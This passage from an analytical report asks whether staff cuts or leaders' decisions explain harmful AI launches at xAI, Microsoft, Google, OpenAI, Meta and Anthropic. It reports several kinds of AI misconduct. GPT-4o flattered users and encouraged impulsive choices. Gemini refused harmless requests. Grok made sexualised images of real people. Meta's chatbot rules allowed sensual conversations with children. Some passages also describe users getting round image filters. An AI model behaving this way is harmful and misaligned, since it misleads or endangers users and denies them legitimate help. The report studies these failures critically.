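French prosecutors had been investigating X's algorithms, and their inquiry also covers Grok's Holocaust denial and sexualised images. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. In May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts judges in charge, and asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

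California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and gave xAI five days to explain what it was doing to stop the abuse. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote to the company. They accepted that other AI services had similar problems but thought Grok deserved special attention. They described its explicit behaviour as "a feature, not a bug" (Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). The Pennsylvania Attorney General called the abuse "all too predictable" and said xAI should have dealt with it before release.

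Lawsuits followed. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, accuses X, xAI and SpaceX of breaking the city's consumer protection rules. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February. KQED reports that four plaintiffs in San José want to bring a class action over sexualised images, and that the company has asked the judge to move the case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. SpaceX told prospective investors that its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

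Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states over the images on 23 November. They accuse SpaceX of misleading people about Grok's safety and knowingly leaving out obvious safeguards (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). SpaceX replied that the users concerned had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards. It said that it acts against their accounts and informs the police (Bearing Drift, *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX*, 2026).

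The most serious allegations concern xAI's intent. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), the states say that xAI chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that was falling behind, and Virginia says that the company saw sexualised images of real people as a market opportunity. The states reportedly cite safety instructions that told Grok to assume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" meant a minor. They also allege that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children were incomplete, leaving the centre unable to act on 90 per cent of them. Le Fil IA's text is an AI-written summary of a Wired article, published without a human check, and it presents only the states' claims. If the instructions are genuine, they would be strong evidence of intent, because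 someone at xAI must have written and approved them.

### Staff cuts or a decision by leaders

The four tests for linking a staff cut to a harmful launch have mixed results here. Twitter's large cuts of 2022–2023 came more than two years before the launch, so the people who left then could not have reviewed the photo editor, which did not yet exist. They might have helped indirectly, for example by building classifiers for new abuse images. The three senior departures at xAI came only a few weeks before the launch, but Grok had been undressing people since the spring, so they cannot explain the original flaw. They may have made the response in January slower or weaker.

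xAI's small safety team was not the result of a known cut at all. No evidence suggests that xAI ever had a large group working on image abuse and then dismissed it. The company seems never to have built one. This still counts as weak capacity, but a study that looked only for layoffs would miss it, and blaming the 2022 cuts for it would be wrong.

It is also uncertain whether the staff who left had worked on this kind of harm. X.ai's departing leaders covered product safety and model behaviour, which would include a photo editor that undresses people, but the small team worried about cyberweapons. The published figures for Twitter give the number of engineers and policy staff who left, but not how many of them had expertise in non-consensual intimate imagery.

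The evidence is clearer on the third test. Safety staff at X warned management more than once that the tool could produce sexual images of children and celebrities. The remaining employees still had the knowledge to predict the problem, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch and had no known contact at xAI, which was building the tool. It is not publicly known whether their warnings reached Musk or xAI's engineers, so some executives may have heard less than others.

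A comparison with rivals is consistent with either explanation. The largest AI companies had bigger safety teams and usually strictly limited edits to pictures of real people. But those limits were policy decisions, and a cautious executive can ban such edits with a very small staff. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who left Meta's responsible AI work in 2023, sees rivals loosening their rules too, as AI companies try to show investors that people will pay for their products.

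How far staffing explains the harm depends partly on whether Musk described the policy accurately. If xAI meant to allow only imaginary adults, its staff had to teach the system to recognise real people and children, write tests for edits that stop short of nudity, and check that the filters worked in every version of Grok. Two or three people whose main concern was cyberweapons could hardly have done all that, and a proper image-abuse team might have prevented much of the harm.

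The record from 2025 makes that reading doubtful. xAI's leaders relaxed the rule against training on sexual material, pressed for longer conversations and left a widely publicised problem in place for six months. Once regulators became involved, the company announced new blocks within about two weeks of the feature's release. It then applied some of them only in countries where the images were illegal. If xAI had been unable to tell a real woman from an imaginary one, it would have struggled to block the images anywhere. Its actions are more consistent with a decision to permit them where it legally could.

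Limited staff probably still made things worse. The new blocks had gaps, users soon found ways around them, and old images stayed online for months, as one would expect if few employees knew how to find this kind of abuse. xAI later decided to recruit abuse specialists, which also suggests that it had too few, although it may have been hiring partly to satisfy regulators.

The evidence therefore suggests that a decision by leaders was the main cause of the launch and that weak staffing added to the damage. X's risk assessment, if it exists, and the messages its safety teams sent to warn management could change this judgement. The regulators and the two states may obtain both.

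## Launches at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta compared

At xAI, its leaders' decisions seem to have mattered more than a shortage of staff, but one company run by Elon Musk is a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Microsoft is a more direct test of the effect of a staff cut, because it shrank and then closed a review team while it was releasing its first generative AI products. Google, OpenAI and Meta also released AI products that they soon had to change or switch off. None appears to have published how many people reviewed its product, or whether it had recently cut any of those jobs.

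### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The ethics and society team helped Microsoft's product designers apply the company's AI principles, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote. As a responsible AI team, it worked on the design of new products and did not handle users' reports of abuse. Its members included engineers, designers and philosophers. They invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people.

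Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had roughly 30 members at its peak in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. On 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was closing the team.

The October cut may have been smaller than these numbers suggest. The figure of 30 dates from two years earlier, and Platformer does not give the team's size just before the reorganisation. Most of the people who left the team that month moved to other jobs at Microsoft, so the company kept their knowledge.

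John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team at a meeting after the reorganisation that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", according to a recording Platformer obtained. He described the pressure from them as "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products could do to society. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, since the pressures remained the same. He also said that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, and that individual product teams would take on more of its work. Microsoft closed the team about five months later.

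The recording suggests that competition was a reason for both the smaller team and the faster launches. Because it was made at the time, it is better evidence of motive than a company's statements after a scandal. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

Moving reviewers into product teams can involve them earlier. But *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, who doubted that Microsoft's arrangement would be stable for long without a central team. A former member of Microsoft's ethics team told Platformer that product staff would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how.

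### The memo on Bing Image Creator

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL·E to make images from text prompts. Tests showed that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team warned in a memo that this could hurt artists financially and damage Microsoft's reputation. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name. The team also objected to OpenAI's terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made, even images that copied someone else's work.

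Microsoft released the tool in a handful of countries that October. Employees told Platformer that the company had adopted neither proposal. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made some other change, but Platformer did not report one. Blocking artists' names was possible by 2025, when OpenAI's image generator in ChatGPT refused to imitate living artists.

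The team found this flaw before the launch, so the cut did not cause Microsoft to miss it, but the team lacked the authority to make the company adopt its remedies. The loss of staff could have done more harm to the products that came next. When Microsoft closed the team, its last members were trying to anticipate what would happen once OpenAI's technology reached users around the world. The Bing chatbot had already come out, and Meyer says its safeguards were not enough to stop it from behaving "like a toxic creep". Nobody has said publicly whether the seven remaining members reviewed the chatbot.

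Microsoft also said that its responsible AI staff had grown over the previous six years. It sent slightly different statements to Platformer and Gizmodo. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Scraps Entire Ethical AI Team Amid AI Boom* highlighted the difference, saying that the first version had placed all of the growth inside the Office of Responsible AI. But Gizmodo's quotation omits an "and" that appears in Platformer's copy, which describes growth "across our product teams and within the Office of Responsible AI".

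The wording also changed in that the first statement described people who, along with everyone else at Microsoft, were "accountable" for the principles, while the second described people in product teams who were "dedicated" to them. Neither statement gives a figure, and the number of staff could have risen over six years but still fallen in the last six months, which is the period that matters here.

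### Designer and the Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X and drew more than 45 million views before they came down, according to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*. Reporters at 404 Media traced the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Designer, Microsoft's image generator, to make sexual pictures of celebrities. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes the original finding that at least one of the tools the Telegram group used was a free Microsoft tool. The finding is strong evidence that the group used Designer, but it does not prove that Designer produced every image that went viral.

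Microsoft added protections to Designer after the reports. Its code of conduct already prohibited sexual images made without consent, but people knew how to get around its safeguards. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, the company said it had "large teams" working on filters, monitoring and abuse detection. An outsider can't tell from that statement whether the safeguards failed despite ample staff or whether Microsoft had too few people.

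Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team ten months earlier, but the team's known memo on the company's image tool doesn't show that Microsoft dismissed people who had predicted the sexual images of Swift. In the memo, the team warned about the copying of artists' work, which is a different harm from sexual images of a real person. Its proposed mitigations would not have helped Swift much. Blocking the names of living artists might have stopped a few requests that used a singer's name, but people can describe a celebrity without naming her. No published evidence shows that the team had warned about sexual images or had specialists in them, though its members may have raised the subject in documents that never leaked.

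### Shane Jones's complaint

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, gave a warning closer in time to the harm. OODA Loop's *Microsoft engineer warns company’s AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights* dates his first tests of Copilot Designer to November 2023, eight months after the tool came out. His findings came too late to influence the launch, but Microsoft could have used them to fix the product before the Swift images appeared.

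Microsoft first told him to take his findings to OpenAI, whose DALL·E 3 model powered the tool. In December he published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, describing weaknesses that let people create "disturbing, violent images". Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it, and he did. He later wrote that he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed it on. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission. CNN reported that he had collected more than 200 worrying images and wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to market it only to adults.

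In one of Jones's main examples, he typed only "car accident" and the tool sometimes added a sexualised woman to the scene. Microsoft needed people to test ordinary requests like this one, as well as investigators who knew how Telegram groups operate and would have tested disguised requests for celebrity nudes. Those investigators might never have typed "car accident", while someone testing ordinary requests would have found Jones's flaw but could easily have missed the flaw the Telegram group used.

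The best comparison available for any of these products comes from Jones, who told the Associated Press that the core problem lay in DALL·E 3, but that ChatGPT, which used the same model, already dealt with many of the faults through its own safeguards (O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If he was right, the technology could be controlled better even while it was new, since OpenAI was already doing so.

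This is one engineer's judgement, sent by text message without a count of failures for each product. Journalists who tried Copilot Designer for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* also got many offensive images, which supports the Microsoft half of his claim. The reason for Microsoft's weaker safeguards is unknown. Microsoft may have had fewer people working on them, given them less time, or cared less about the result.

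Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones said he had spent three months trying to get the problems addressed. The company left the tool online. Neowin's *Designer ai* reports that Microsoft blocked some more prompts a few days after he raised further concerns.

### Google's Gemini images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew people of colour when asked for a German soldier from 1943, and Google stopped it from making images of people within about three weeks of the launch. In his letter to the board soon afterwards, Jones asked Microsoft to follow Google's example.

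*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a post by a Google senior vice president, explained the failure. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted users around the world to see a range of people when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

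The harm came from a safeguard that overcorrected. Google had added it in response to an old and fair criticism that image generators show too few kinds of people. A competent review could have caught the problem, since ordinary users could reveal it with a short request. Reviewers would have needed to test requests that named a time and place, and to agree on what each picture should show.

A team that tested only for bias might have readily approved the feature, because it wanted to see varied pictures. Staff who had handled appeals might have asked sooner what problems the correction would cause. This is a guess, because Raghavan's post does not describe the reviewers.

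There is also nothing in the post about internal warnings or who approved the release. No evidence connects Google's job cuts of early 2023, at Jigsaw or elsewhere, to Gemini, so we can learn very little about staff cuts from this case. It is better evidence that safety work can go wrong when nobody checks its side effects, and that a company can quickly turn off a prominent feature when it wants to. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

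### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its own failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In late April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

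The flaw arose in training. OpenAI has a model answer many requests, scores the answers on qualities such as accuracy and safety, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI believed the problem may have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

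OpenAI then reviewed the update in several stages. It ran prepared tests of the model's abilities and personality. Its safety tests could block a launch, but most of them covered harm that a malicious user might do and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, an exercise the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one.

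None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the review did not include their work. The trial with users could not make up for the missing test because it measured approval, and people who enjoy being flattered are likely to give flattery a thumbs-up.

Some of the expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". They were concerned mostly about its tone and style and had not identified sycophancy as the problem. The automated tests and the user trial had produced good results, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was putting those results ahead of the testers' concerns (Willison (2025)).

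OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and does not name who made the decision. It gives no staffing figures, and there is no known cut to the people who did this review. Ten more testers with the same vague unease would probably not have changed the decision, but one good test for sycophancy would have given executives a number to compare with their other results. OpenAI lacked tools like this, and perhaps knowledge of people who turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it admitted it had not focused on. Somebody who had worked with users in crisis might have pointed out that a chatbot that agrees with everything is dangerous for a person considering something terrible.

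OpenAI acted quickly once it saw the problem. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgement, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates early. The first promise gives testers more authority without adding staff. OpenAI's account is unusually useful because the company admits that it overrode doubts from people inside, though it has an obvious interest in looking frank and responsible.

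### Meta's chatbot rules

At Meta, the flaw was in the written policy. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards let a chatbot engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and compliment a child's attractiveness, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

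The document lists Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, as having approved it. This makes it clearer who decided at Meta than at Google or OpenAI. A simple shortage of reviewers is also an unlikely explanation for the rules, because several departments had reviewed them and someone had written examples of acceptable and unacceptable compliments.

Other parts of the standards covered likely abuse in enough detail to show that Meta knew how users behave. The system had to reject requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift. If a user asked for her topless with her hands covering her breasts, it could respond with a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish. Global News does not mention child-safety specialists among those who approved the document, though Meta may have consulted some. If it did not, its mistake was in choosing reviewers, since it had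 enough of them.

Other passages seemed to treat the company's own software as leniently as a social network treats its users' posts. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception that let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies platforms' speech rules, said that producing such material was morally and technically a different question from letting a user post it.

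Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors. Meta therefore had a general policy that forbade such conversations and a detailed manual that allowed some of them. Staff and contractors were supposed to use the manual when training the chatbots, so the general policy can't have protected children very well. Stone also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

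No internal warning about these passages is known, but outsiders had warned Meta about its chatbots. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had found sexually suggestive chatbots that resembled children. Senator Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023. In a second letter, published by his office, Markey wrote that Meta had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. Meta actually removed the passages before the story appeared, but it did so because Reuters had the document and had sent questions. Meta later stopped its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as conversations about self-harm, according to The Decoder (2025).

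The standards show what Meta permitted, but not how many children had such conversations. They also can't be linked to the company's layoffs. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether an experienced child-safety team had left before the approval without knowing who wrote the passages and when.

### Launches that companies delayed or limited

Companies sometimes hold a product back, as Microsoft did with Recall. Microsoft announced the feature for its new AI computers on 20 May 2024, saying it would take frequent screenshots so that users could search their past activity. Security and privacy experts immediately objected that the screenshots could contain sensitive information (ITPro's *Microsoft delays roll-out of Windows Recall feature after pressure from security community*).

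Microsoft had planned a broad preview of Recall for 18 June. Five days earlier, it announced that the feature would go first to members of its Windows Insider testing programme, to make sure it met the company's standards for quality and security (Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024)). GeekWire reported that the company later moved this limited preview to October.

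The delay came 15 months after Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, so the company could still delay a launch without that team. But the public warnings came from outsiders, after Microsoft had announced the feature and set a release date. Its own reviewers may have missed the problem, or they may have reported it and been overruled until the publicity strengthened their case. The risk was also mainly one of information security, a field with its own experts and a large community of outsiders who test Microsoft's products for free. No comparable group of volunteers tests image generators for sexual deepfakes before release.

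In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the pause would last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers. The company itself had found that these filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

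News reports partly confused the pause on general release with a second decision that Amodei announced in the same essay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks applies to the training of the next model, and that no safety incident prompted it. The pause on general release has no fixed length and depends on the quality of the filters.

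Anthropic was adding safety staff at the time. Nolan reports that in recent months it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group had trained or run models. That work gave them engineering skills they could apply to the filters, but it would not have taught them how blackmailers choose their victims.

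A company can also release a product to a few customers and withhold it from everyone else. In June 2026 Anthropic made its Fable 5 model public but restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability. It had given about 150 organisations an earlier preview in April (TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026)). This works well when only specialists need the dangerous ability. It would be harder with an image editor, because changing the colour of a dress and removing the dress rely on similar features.

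Almost everything known about Anthropic's pause comes from its chief executive, who was also arguing for new AI laws. The company had just gone public and faced protests from former allies in AI safety, so it had reasons to advertise its caution. Its shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement. But pausing new releases reduces a company's sales, and outsiders may be able to check some of the chief executive's account. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that independent evaluators have begun working inside the company, with access similar to employees'.

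### The cases against the four tests

The table applies the four tests for linking a staff cut to a harmful launch. It includes the delayed products for comparison and covers Grok in a single row.

| Case | Staff cut before launch? | Had the lost staff handled this harm? | Warning inside the company before launch? | Comparison with similar products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator, copying of artists (October 2022) | In the same month | Yes, though most moved to other jobs at Microsoft | Yes, in the memo | OpenAI refused to imitate living artists in 2025 |
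| Microsoft Designer, sexual images (January 2024) | Yes, ten months before the images spread | No evidence | None known; Jones complained after release | ChatGPT had better safeguards on the same model, according to Jones |
| Gemini images of people (February 2024) | Company-wide cuts in 2023; link unknown | Unknown | None known | No comparison with known staffing |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | None known | Not applicable | Partly: some testers were uneasy | No comparison with known staffing |
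| Meta's chatbot rules (August 2025) | Company-wide cuts in 2022–2023; date of rules unknown | Unknown | None known; warnings from outside | No comparison with known staffing |
| Grok image editing (December 2025) | Yes, at Twitter; three leaders also left xAI weeks before | Partly | Yes, from X's safety teams | Rivals with larger teams usually restricted such edits |
| Recall, delayed (June 2024) | Yes, 15 months earlier | No evidence | None known; outside experts objected | No comparison with known staffing |
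| Anthropic's paused models (November 2026) | None known; the company added safety staff | Not applicable | Yes, the company found its filters too weak | No comparison with known staffing |

Bing Image Creator is the only case that clearly involved both a cut and the loss of staff who had worked on the harm in question, and those staff gave their warning before the launch. xAI, Microsoft and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI went ahead despite internal concerns, while Anthropic stopped because of what it found. The companies differed in who had the authority to act on a warning.

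Internal warnings often stay secret, so a gap in the table does not necessarily mean that there were none. The last column is the weakest because no two similar products here both have staffing figures.

### Why the record favours failures

These cases became public because something went wrong, someone leaked a document, or a company chose to make an announcement. Newspapers don't report flaws that reviewers find and engineers fix before release. The public learned of Recall's delay only because Microsoft had already announced a release date. A list of known cases therefore greatly overrepresents failures and can't show what share of launches go wrong.

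Staff cuts may also make a company's failures more likely to reach the press, because dismissed employees have less reason to protect their employer than employees who hope for a promotion. Platformer published the Microsoft memo and the recording a week after the company closed the team.

Suppose companies release 200 AI products in a year, half of them after a staff cut, and 10 in each group fail badly. Journalists hear about 8 of the 10 failures that followed cuts, because former employees talk to them, but only 4 of the other 10. The public sees twice as many failures after cuts, although the cuts had no effect. The apparent ratio of failures is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rates, here 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4), or 2.

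The bias can also hide a real effect. A company that dismisses its investigators may lose the people who would have noticed and reported abuse. If cuts doubled the number of failures from 10 to 20 but halved the chance of each being reported from 80 to 40 per cent, the public would see 8 failures in each group and conclude that the cuts had no effect. Without some idea of the reporting rates, nobody can tell whether the known cases overstate or understate the effect of the cuts.

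Incident databases can reduce the reliance on whichever scandals people remember. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems and sorts them by product and developer. Its entry on Microsoft Designer records the date of the Swift images and the name of the tool, and researchers can look for other incidents involving the same company. The database also accepts submissions, so it can include cases that got little attention.

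But such a database depends on people noticing and reporting harms. It has no entries for launches that went well, so researchers can't use it to calculate the rate of incidents per launch. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of damage, because the Swift images, which were viewed 45 million times, count as one incident, and an embarrassing picture that few people saw could too. The Designer entry does not show how many people had reviewed the tool or whether anyone had warned about it.

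A better sample would start from a list of every AI product that a group of companies released in a given period, chosen before anyone knew how the products would turn out. Researchers would then need dated staffing records, test results and internal objections for all of them, including the launches that went smoothly, and for products that were never released. The assessments that the Digital Services Act requires before certain launches could supply some of this information for the largest services in Europe, since companies must write them regardless of how the launch turns out.
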